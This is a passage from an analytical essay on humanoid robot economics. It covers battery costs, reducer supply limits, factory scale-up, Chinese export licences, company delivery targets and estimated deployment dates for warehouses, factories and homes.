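Batteries limit working time and add to upkeep. The G1's battery holds 9 ampere-hours and its charger supplies 5 amperes, so a full charge takes at least 1.8 hours. The robot runs for about two hours on that charge, so with one battery it could work only about half the time. A second battery, which cost $750 in early 2025, would solve this. If each battery lasts 500 full charges, or 1,000 hours of work, batteries would take up 75 cents of the $1 an hour allowed for upkeep. Over 10,000 hours, the robot would use up ten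 batteries, worth $7,500, more than half its purchase price.

Faster charging reduces the need for spare batteries. Mchunu reports 1X's claim that six minutes of charging gives NEO an hour of use. If that rate holds for a full charge, NEO could work about 90% of the time on one battery.

Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. Wheeled robots struggle on slopes and rough ground, but most factory and warehouse floors are flat. A home with stairs is one of the few places where a buyer might have to pay for a robot with legs.

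### Why robots can't follow the price of chips

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argues that machines that move real loads can't become exponentially cheaper as computers did, although some people expect humanoids to. Computing became cheap because engineers kept making circuits with less material. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing, so it still works with far fewer electrons. Brooks counts about 22 halvings of the current, which reduced it by a factor of roughly 4 million.

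A robot that lifts a 10-kilogram box can't shrink in the same way, because the box still weighs 10 kilograms. Brooks guesses that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be. He therefore expects prices to fall to a quarter of their current level at best, which is far from enough for robot labor to cost pennies an hour.

His argument about material is convincing, but prices also depend on production volume, suppliers' margins and competition. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90% on four-legged robots, with the cheapest now about $1,600. In June 2026, Unitree cut the R1's starting price in China from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026). A two-armed version starts at $3,930 (CnTechPost, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid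 robot starting at $3,930*, 2026). Unitree also sells a single arm with seven joints from 9,900 yuan, or about $1,400 (TechNode, *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900*, 2026).

These price cuts show that small robots for light work can already be cheap. They don't refute Brooks, because the R1's arm can lift only about 2 kilograms.

A fourfold price cut would also lower the formula's cost per human-equivalent hour, from $72 to $31 for the $130,000 robot and from $25 to $19 for the $20,000 robot. Brooks is right that cheaper hardware won't bring labor costs down to pennies. Even if the hardware were free, upkeep and supervision would still cost $17 per human-equivalent hour for a robot working at a quarter of human speed.

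### The reducer ceiling

If robots became useful and affordable, the next limit would be how many robots factories could make. Denain and Rivière, who graded robots' abilities for Epoch AI, studied this in April 2026. They estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but they don't expect this trend to be reliable, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than productive work.

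So far, growth has roughly continued. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, somewhat below the 64,000 that doubling every six months would produce. Estimates vary widely, though. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one worldwide count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000.

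To find which part would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot. The tightest limit came from reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Some are planetary reducers, used in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs, and for these the division is

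3,000,000 planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same result, with about 2 million made each year and four in each robot. The ceilings for other parts are higher:

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
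| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are no obstacle. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids is about nine times the likely output for 2026, so reducers don't limit production today. The practical ceiling is lower, because 500,000 humanoids would use the world's entire supply of planetary reducers, and four-legged robots need them too. Each four-legged robot uses about four by Denain and Rivière's figures, so the 81,000 built in 2025 took more than a tenth of that supply.

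Suppliers can also make more parts. Reducers, for example, require micrometre precision, but not the clean rooms and nanometre precision of chip production. Denain and Rivière add that Chinese suppliers accept lower margins, invest heavily and work close to the robot makers, which lets them improve their parts quickly.

### The count for Tesla's hand

Dexterous hands could lower the ceiling by using many more reducers. Denain and Rivière write that Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, but that appears to be the total for both hands. According to Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed*, Tesla's patents describe 25 for each hand and forearm, with 23 for the hand and two for the wrist. This agrees with Musk's remark to investors, reported by Teslarati, that most of the hand's actuators are in the forearm.

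The correction doesn't change their main warning that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot. The humanoid in their calculation has about 22 reducers, so adding one for each of 50 actuators would bring the total to 72, slightly more than triple. If all the extra ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 62 of that type instead of 12. Annual world output of 12 million would then be enough for about 194,000 robots, well below the ceiling of 500,000. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the usual ones, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

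Tesla is having trouble with the hands of its Optimus robot long before it could face a world shortage of reducers. The company raised output about tenfold within months, but problems with the hands and with automated equipment still hold up its production lines (The Information, *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*). The robot has about 10,000 unique parts, and Tesla is building its manufacturing base from scratch, whereas Chinese makers can buy motors and actuators from an existing smartphone supply chain (The Next Web, *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*). In October 2026, Musk postponed the first customer deliveries to late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

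This problem affects warehouses and light manufacturing less because, as Denain and Rivière point out, much of the work there doesn't require a fully dexterous hand.

### Factories and output in 2030

If demand for robots rose suddenly, output would lag because makers would first need more factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started. If money were not a constraint, Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

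By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

The floor space estimate is uncertain because it is based on one small factory. RoboFab, owned by the humanoid maker Agility, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it can reach 60% of that, or 6,000 a year. It currently makes only 150 to 500, so output would have to rise by a factor of 12 to 40. The assumption is still plausible, because at 6,000 a year RoboFab would make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars.

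Their scenarios for 2030 start with a large jump in demand at the end of 2027, after robots become able to do most manual work. They assume that capital is essentially unlimited, that people run the expansion, and that robots don't yet help build more robots. By the end of 2027, they expect makers to be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, a factor of 2.52 each year.

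One estimate relies on history. In the most comparable past cases, such as tank production in the Second World War, a jump in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Over three years, that gives a range from

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

to

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million. Their other estimate considers how quickly factories and parts suppliers could grow, and it is lower:

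| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their assessment | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | Reducer output about four times today's |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible | Much faster growth in reducers, and several waves of factories finished on time |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Exceptional growth in reducers, and probably simple hands |

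The lower estimate is more believable. The historical calculation assumes rapid growth starts immediately, but makers would probably spend much of 2028 building factories. Reducer suppliers' current plans are also consistent with doubling output by 2028 and quadrupling it by 2030, and four times 500,000 is 2 million humanoids a year.

If robots work at a quarter of human speed, with a 95% success rate and a 20-hour working day, 3 million of them would do about as much work as 1.8 million people on eight-hour shifts. Making the robots faster would add labor without requiring more reducers.

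All these scenarios assume that robots will become useful enough by the end of 2027 to cause the jump in demand. If they don't, makers will have little reason to build the factories, and the limit on reducer supply won't matter much.

### Export licences for joints

Trade policy could also create shortages outside China. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need licences for certain items related to legged robots. China's commerce ministry says that armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet its requirements (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). Unitree's shares fell after the announcement (Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026)).

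China's export licence rules cover legged and wheeled robots above weight limits of 65 to 80 kilograms, integrated robot joints, and robot software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). The R1 and G1 weigh 27 to 35 kilograms, so foreign laboratories can probably still buy them without a licence. The H2, at about 70 kilograms, may need one.

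The controls on joints could have a larger effect, because an integrated joint contains both the motor and its reducer. Even if reducers were plentiful worldwide, a Western company that assembles humanoids from Chinese joints would need its supplier to obtain a licence. Denain and Rivière published their estimates seven months before the announcement, and they rely partly on Chinese suppliers expanding quickly. If licences are delayed, the shortage would affect Western makers first, and they already take more than twice as long as Chinese makers to build a new factory.

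## What the constraints imply for deployment dates

Forecasts of when robots will be widely used range from a few years to several decades. Some of the disagreement is about how hard the remaining problems are, but much of it comes from forecasters using "deployment" to mean different things.

### Three levels of deployment

The lowest level is first paid use, when a customer pays for a robot to do real work. The next is profit without subsidy, when a robot saves its user more than it costs and its maker no longer needs investors to cover its losses. The highest is mass use, which could mean that robots do a tenth of the work in a setting or that a tenth of homes have one.

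Agility's humanoid, Digit, has reached only the first level. The logistics company GXO signed a contract for it in 2024, and Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That averages about 200 totes per weekday over two years for the whole site, where Agility lists three robots. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Humanoids could therefore be said to have arrived at this warehouse in 2024, if a signed contract counts as arrival, or not before 2028, if they must first earn a return.

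Agility listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, after revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year. Its managers have told investors that one robot could bring in about $500,000 over five years, or $100,000 a year. At that rate, three or four robots would earn the company's first-half revenue in six months.

Whether Digit is worth $100,000 a year depends on how fast it works. If it runs 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, it costs about $21 per operating hour. At the 98% accuracy that Agility reports, doing an hour of a person's work would also cost about $21 if Digit is as fast as a person, and about $43 if it is half as fast. Neither company publishes how many totes Digit moves per hour, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

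Investment is a separate matter. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* revisits a prediction that funding would trail off because humanoids had no proven market. Funding instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. Those doubts about the market may still prove right, because investors were paying for the possibility that general AI would make robots useful later.

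### How requirements combine into a date

A setting opens to robots when they meet its last remaining requirement. If requirement number i is met in year Tᵢ, the setting opens in year

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose household robots understood language well enough in 2025 and will be cheap enough in 2028, dexterous enough in 2029, reliable enough in 2031 and approved as safe in 2033. They would then reach homes in 2033, when the last requirement is met. A breakthrough that made them dexterous enough two years earlier would be progress, but it wouldn't change that date. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence about language understanding, but they should change deployment forecasts little, because understanding was probably not the last requirement to be met.

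Uncertainty pushes the date back further. If each of the five requirements has an 80% chance of being met by 2033, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are met is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. If a single advance would meet all five, the chance stays at 80%. The actual chance is probably between these figures, since better AI would help with both dexterity and reliability but do much less for worn gears.

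The formula leaves out two things. First, some requirements have to be met one after another, so their durations add up. Nobody can certify a robot before its design is finished, so finishing the design a year early does bring the deployment date forward. Second, customers can drop a requirement by changing the job. A fence removes the need for a robot to be safe near people, and a remote operator makes up for a policy that often fails. The deployment date therefore depends on the easiest arrangement that somebody will pay for, and warehouses and factories have many more such arrangements than homes do.

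### Huang, Brooks and Holson

Three of the best-known forecasts come from Rodney Brooks, Benjie Holson and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers. Scientific American quotes Huang's and Brooks's forecasts, and Holson gave his in an interview with the magazine.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it is about | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2025 | "a few-years-away problem" | General progress, no level given | About 2028 |
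| Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | Late 2035 |
| Holson | 2026 | At least six years | Home robots | About 2032 |

Huang's forecast is the hardest to score because it is unclear how widely he expected humanoids to be used. If they were doing a few paid jobs in 2028, the forecast would be right unless he meant a robot in every factory.

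Brooks's and Holson's dates are closer than they look, because Brooks is estimating when humanoids will make money, while Holson's home robot needn't be a humanoid. For safety, Holson prefers a "centaur", with arms and a head on a wheeled base.

Holson's change of mind is the most informative of the three. He had expected the hardest of his Olympic tasks to take a year or more, but a robot did most of them within about three months. He told Scientific American that he used to put home robots at least 15 years away because he thought even a useful demonstration was a long way off. Those demonstrations have now happened, and he expects reliability and safety to take up most of the six years left for turning them into a product. A change of table, lighting or sock can still make the robot fail, and each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

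Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate that Aitu's fabric-separating robots, which Xinhua describes as humanoids, pay for themselves in 18 months. If that is right, a humanoid with at least a little dexterity is close to being profitable about nine years earlier than Brooks forecast. But the estimate covers a narrow job and nobody independent has checked it, so it isn't enough to show that his forecast is wrong.

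The dispute could also depend on what counts as a humanoid. Brooks expects that within fifteen years the word will cover machines with wheels, one or three arms, and suction cups for hands, and he predicts there will be plenty of them. A wheeled robot that made a profit in 2029 would fit that prediction, but a company selling it as a humanoid could claim to have proved him wrong.

Brooks and Agility disagree more precisely about safety. Brooks thinks nobody will certify full-size walking robots to share space with people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk. In the comments under his essay, a reader writing for Agility called 24 months (around late 2027) a conservative estimate for a robot that can safely leave its fenced area in a factory or warehouse. Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative "until they are not". Agility's forecast is one of the few in robotics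 with a clear date and test.

Forecasting sites may supply more forecasts of deployment dates. Denain and Rivière published questions on the future of robotics with Metaculus, which scores people's probability estimates once the answers are known. They also give an example of a trend line that could mislead badly. If humanoid production kept doubling at its recent pace, it would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, an extrapolation they call highly speculative.

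### How company targets have fared

Robot makers give the earliest deployment dates and have a financial reason to do so. Tesla, Figure and 1X have all made promises that can now be compared with what they had delivered by late 2026.

| Target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tesla: sell Optimus to outside customers | Musk has moved first deliveries to about the end of 2027 |
| Tesla: build over 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
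| Figure: build thousands of robots in a year | 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026 |
| Figure: run a fleet of robots at BMW | One robot working at a time |
| Figure: do long chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% of household trials completed |
| 1X: ship the first NEO robots in 2026 | Some buyers will wait longer |

Tesla has made more progress in manufacturing its robots than in improving what they can do. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of the new machines go to internal testing, training and data collection. Those that work in Tesla's own plants stay in supervised areas and do tasks that engineers specifically programmed. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to meet stricter durability standards than the one now in production.

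In October Musk set his current date for large-scale production, the fourth quarter of 2027. He kept to that date in December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). But Tesla still has to solve the problems with hands, durability and AI that led to the postponement. Lambert reports, for example, that it has yet to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. By the rule for combining dates, a delay in solving any of the three problems delays the robot.

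Figure's work at BMW shows why claims about robot "fleets" need checking. The company's founder, Brett Adcock, described a fleet of robots doing a whole operation at the carmaker's plant, but Fortune (2025) reported that BMW's account differed from his. A later Forbes investigation, summarized in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), found that one robot worked at a time while another charged. A promotional video from June 2026 showed four robots at BMW, but the carmaker said only one did the job. BMW does confirm that Figure's machines moved about 90,000 parts.

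Robot production also fell short of plans. After its valuation reached $39 billion in September 2025, Figure planned to go from thousands of robots "this year" to a million a year, according to Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026, at a tenth of the cost of the previous model, according to Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026).

At the start of 2026, Adcock's goal was a robot that could enter an unfamiliar house and do a long task, such as washing a basket of clothes from start to finish. In September the company reported that the robot had succeeded in 237 of 420 household trials across 30 homes that were new to it, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). In November Adcock said he hoped the robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but he couldn't promise it. That moves the goal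 to about May 2027, and no outsider has tested the robot in a home.

1X made the most concrete promise to consumers. The Robot Report wrote that buyers who paid $20,000 for its NEO robot would get priority delivery in 2026. 1X's *NEO Factory* says the first robots will ship this year but some customers will get theirs later. The company also aims to build 10,000 in its California factory's first year. Early units from the factory went to 1X's own testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Even if 1X ships on time, remote operators will do some of the work, so the promised date is for first paid use and is weak evidence of when NEO can work without them.

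All three companies have done better at building robots than at getting useful work out of them, as one would expect if software and durability are the tighter limits. Production figures are therefore a poor guide to when robots will start earning money.

### Orders and valuations

Three recent deals each mention 1,000 robots.

| Robot maker | Customer | What the parties have agreed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
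| Agility | One customer, a related party | Three-year contract worth over $300 million, subject to milestones and specifications | Deliveries from 2027 |
| Apptronik | GXO | Letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots | Four years, starting in late 2027 |
| Hexagon | Schaeffler | Plan that could eventually reach 1,000 | No date for the full number |

None of the deals guarantees 1,000 working robots. Agility has built about ten robots of the model in its contract, and "related party" means the customer has ties to Agility beyond the purchase. GXO's letter lets it buy fewer. GXO also rents robots from Agility and a third maker, Reflex, so it doesn't depend on any one maker. Even if all three deals were fulfilled, the 3,000 robots would equal less than a tenth of the number of humanoids makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

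Hexagon's plan is the most interesting technically. Its president, Arnaud Robert, told Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, that the robots would work across several factories and move between jobs as demand changed. At BMW, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, Aeon, carries a spoiler to another line about 30 metres away. A conveyor or a fixed arm would be hard to justify for many small jobs like this, but a robot that switched between them could stay busy all day. Hexagon's business case depends on transfer between jobs, and on cycle time and human intervention, the two numbers that Robert says matter most to the company.

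Valuations are even weaker evidence about deployment dates than orders are. Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet but is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Skild AI, which also develops robot software, was valued at $14 billion in January and said in September that its revenue was running at over $100 million a year.

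Such prices can make sense even if robots don't arrive soon. Ignoring interest, a one in ten chance that a company will eventually be worth $200 billion is worth $20 billion today, however long that takes. An investor could agree with Brooks about the date and still buy the shares. Physical Intelligence itself warns that robotic surgery, construction and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". If so, a better general model won't bring robots into all of these fields at once.

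### The comparison with self-driving cars

Holson uses Waymo as an example of how long it can take to get from a demonstration to a product. Its cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If household robots in 2025 were where Waymo was in 2009, the same 15 years would lead to 2040, eight years after Holson's own earliest date. The length of the wait depends on how widespread deployment has to be, though, since Waymo sold rides in Phoenix for several years before Holson could buy one.

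The comparison with self-driving cars is most useful for showing how long it takes to reduce rare failures. A car that handles ordinary traffic must still cope with a fallen tree or a police officer's hand signals, just as a robot that can clear a table must still cope with broken glass. Introducing robots one warehouse at a time also resembles Waymo's gradual expansion from one area to the next.

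Another parallel with self-driving cars is the reliance on remote human help. Brooks points out that "self-driving" once meant that nobody would intervene after the passenger chose a destination. It now covers cars that people monitor from a distance and occasionally direct. The same shift is happening with home robots that have remote operators, so companies could announce the arrival of the home robot years before it works on its own.

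In other ways robots have the harder job. A household robot has to handle nearly everything it meets, while a car only has to avoid hitting things, and homes vary more than roads. Training data is also harder to collect for robots. Tesla gathered its driving data from cars that customers had paid for, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Lambert reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

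Robots also have advantages that Waymo lacked. A wheeled robot that is unsure what to do with a sock can stop and ask, but a car on a motorway can't stop for a minute while it works out what to do. Most of the robot's mistakes won't kill anyone. Engineers in 2009 also had nothing like today's VLMs.

Fifteen years seems too long for factories and warehouses, where customers can simplify the job and keep people away. It is a reasonable warning about homes, especially for walking robots, which can't safely stop and cut their power. This one case shows that a product can come more than a decade after a good demonstration, even at a well-funded company, but it can't establish a typical delay.

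### AI researchers and robots that build robots

All of these dates assume that people do the engineering at roughly the present speed, which might not hold with advanced general AI. In Project Fetch, Claude took under ten minutes on robot programming tasks that had taken assisted people three hours. If AI could do the rest of a roboticist's work as quickly, it could write control software, design grippers and joints, plan experiments and analyse the results, and companies could run thousands of copies. Every constraint would then ease at the same time, including the slowest one, which has to ease for deployment to come sooner.

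Robots could then help produce more robots. Denain and Rivière note that robot arms already help make other robots. Capable humanoids could also help build factories, speed up the production of parts, and generate data for training better robots. Denain and Rivière leave this effect out of their 2030 scenarios, but they expect it to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production.

The usual reply is that AI can speed up thinking but can't speed up the physical world. The total time for a project is roughly

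time = physical work + (thinking ÷ speed-up).

Suppose a household robot needs ten more years of development at today's pace, six for thinking and four for physical work such as building prototypes and running trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. The physical work does set a minimum of four years, however fast the thinking becomes, but AI would still have cut the wait by more than half.

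The minimum time to deployment depends on which physical steps companies can run in parallel. Safety trials can be split among many robots, so the 300,000 hours that would take 100 robots about six months would take 1,000 robots under three weeks. Testing more joints at once doesn't shorten a durability test, because each joint still has to run for 10,000 hours, which takes 14 months. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the joint, but they then have to assume that overloading wears it out in the same way as normal use.

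Building a new factory also takes at least six months, even with unlimited money. Approval depends on regulators and on the public's tolerance for accidents. Holson thinks robot makers are hoping for a machine so valuable that society accepts its dangers, as it did with cars. AI can help a company prepare its evidence, but parents will still decide how much risk to accept from a robot in the kitchen.

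The effect of robots building robots depends on how much labor it takes to build one, including the labor in its parts and materials. The $20,000 humanoid that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, with 95% success, does about 1,700 human-equivalent hours of work a year. If its whole price were labor at $20 an hour, building one would take 1,000 hours. A population of such robots could then double in about five months if they did nothing but build more robots. With a $130,000 robot, doubling would take about two and a half years.

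These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that robots can do every job from mining to gear grinding. They also exclude the machines those jobs require. A robot can't make reducers with its hands, so the number of grinding machines would have to grow too.

Gear reducers and finished factories are scarcer than labor at first, so they are what limit robot production. Robots that replace assembly workers would do little to increase the supply of either, so AI that designed a joint with fewer precision gears might help sooner than those robots would.

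The acceleration argument is therefore strongest where the remaining problems are in software. AI could bring advances in transfer and dexterity forward by years. It can do less for a carmaker whose robots overheat, although it might help design a motor that runs cooler.

### Warehouses, factories and homes

The table gives rough dates for humanoids and other general-purpose robots. The later dates are inferred from the evidence on each constraint, assuming no dramatic speed-up from AI.

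| Setting | First paid use | Profit without subsidy | Mass use | Main constraint on the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2024 | About 2028 | Early 2030s | Cost of the work, set by speed and interventions |
| Factory | By 2025 | Already claimed for a few narrow jobs, about 2028 to 2030 for varied ones | Early to mid-2030s | Durability and time to teach each job |
| Home | Around the end of 2026, with remote operators | 2032 or later | Late 2030s | Transfer and safety near people |

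Warehouses come first because special-purpose robots already do much of the work there. That also makes them a difficult market for humanoids, which have to beat both people and cheaper machines. Kelleher's estimate of a couple of years until a return on investment is the best available, since GXO knows its own costs and has no robots to sell. That schedule is tight because Agility plans to put its next model, Digit 5, on general sale at the end of 2027, and Apptronik's robots would reach GXO at about the same time. A return in 2028 would have to come within about a year of their arrival.

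Deployment dates for factories are harder to estimate because the evidence conflicts. In the Chinese electronics trial that Xinhua described, a robot cut the time for one step on a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9, but Renault's robots overheated within hours. A factory with one light, repetitive job may be able to profit from a robot now, while a car plant has to wait for more durable motors and hands.

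No one knows how many humanoids work in factories. Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst, attributes about half of Chinese demand for humanoids to factories, whereas manufacturing accounted for 12.8% of worldwide shipments, according to Gasgoo. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. A forecast based on shipments could therefore start with a count of working humanoids that is off by a factor of several.

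Figure's 56% success rate is a useful starting point for homes. To reach 99%, its failure rate would have to halve between five and six times. If it halved every year, Figure would reach 99% in early 2032, about when Holson's six years end. If it halved every six months, Figure would reach 99% in mid-2029. Nobody has published enough results from homes to show which pace is realistic.

Data may come faster than Holson assumed. Koetsier reports that Figure now receives 81 minutes of video every second from contributors in 112 countries. At that rate, it would collect about 43 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's 876 million hours in roughly 20 years. If transfer depends mainly on varied video, robots could do chores reliably much sooner.

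But faster data collection would do little for safety. Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, has sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has ruled on the claims. Adcock says that sales to consumers will have to wait until the robots have proved safe and reliable.

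Mass use in homes would take longer still. Putting a robot in a tenth of American homes would take about 13 million robots. That is more than four years of the world's output, even at 3 million a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by 2030, and it would leave none for warehouses and factories.
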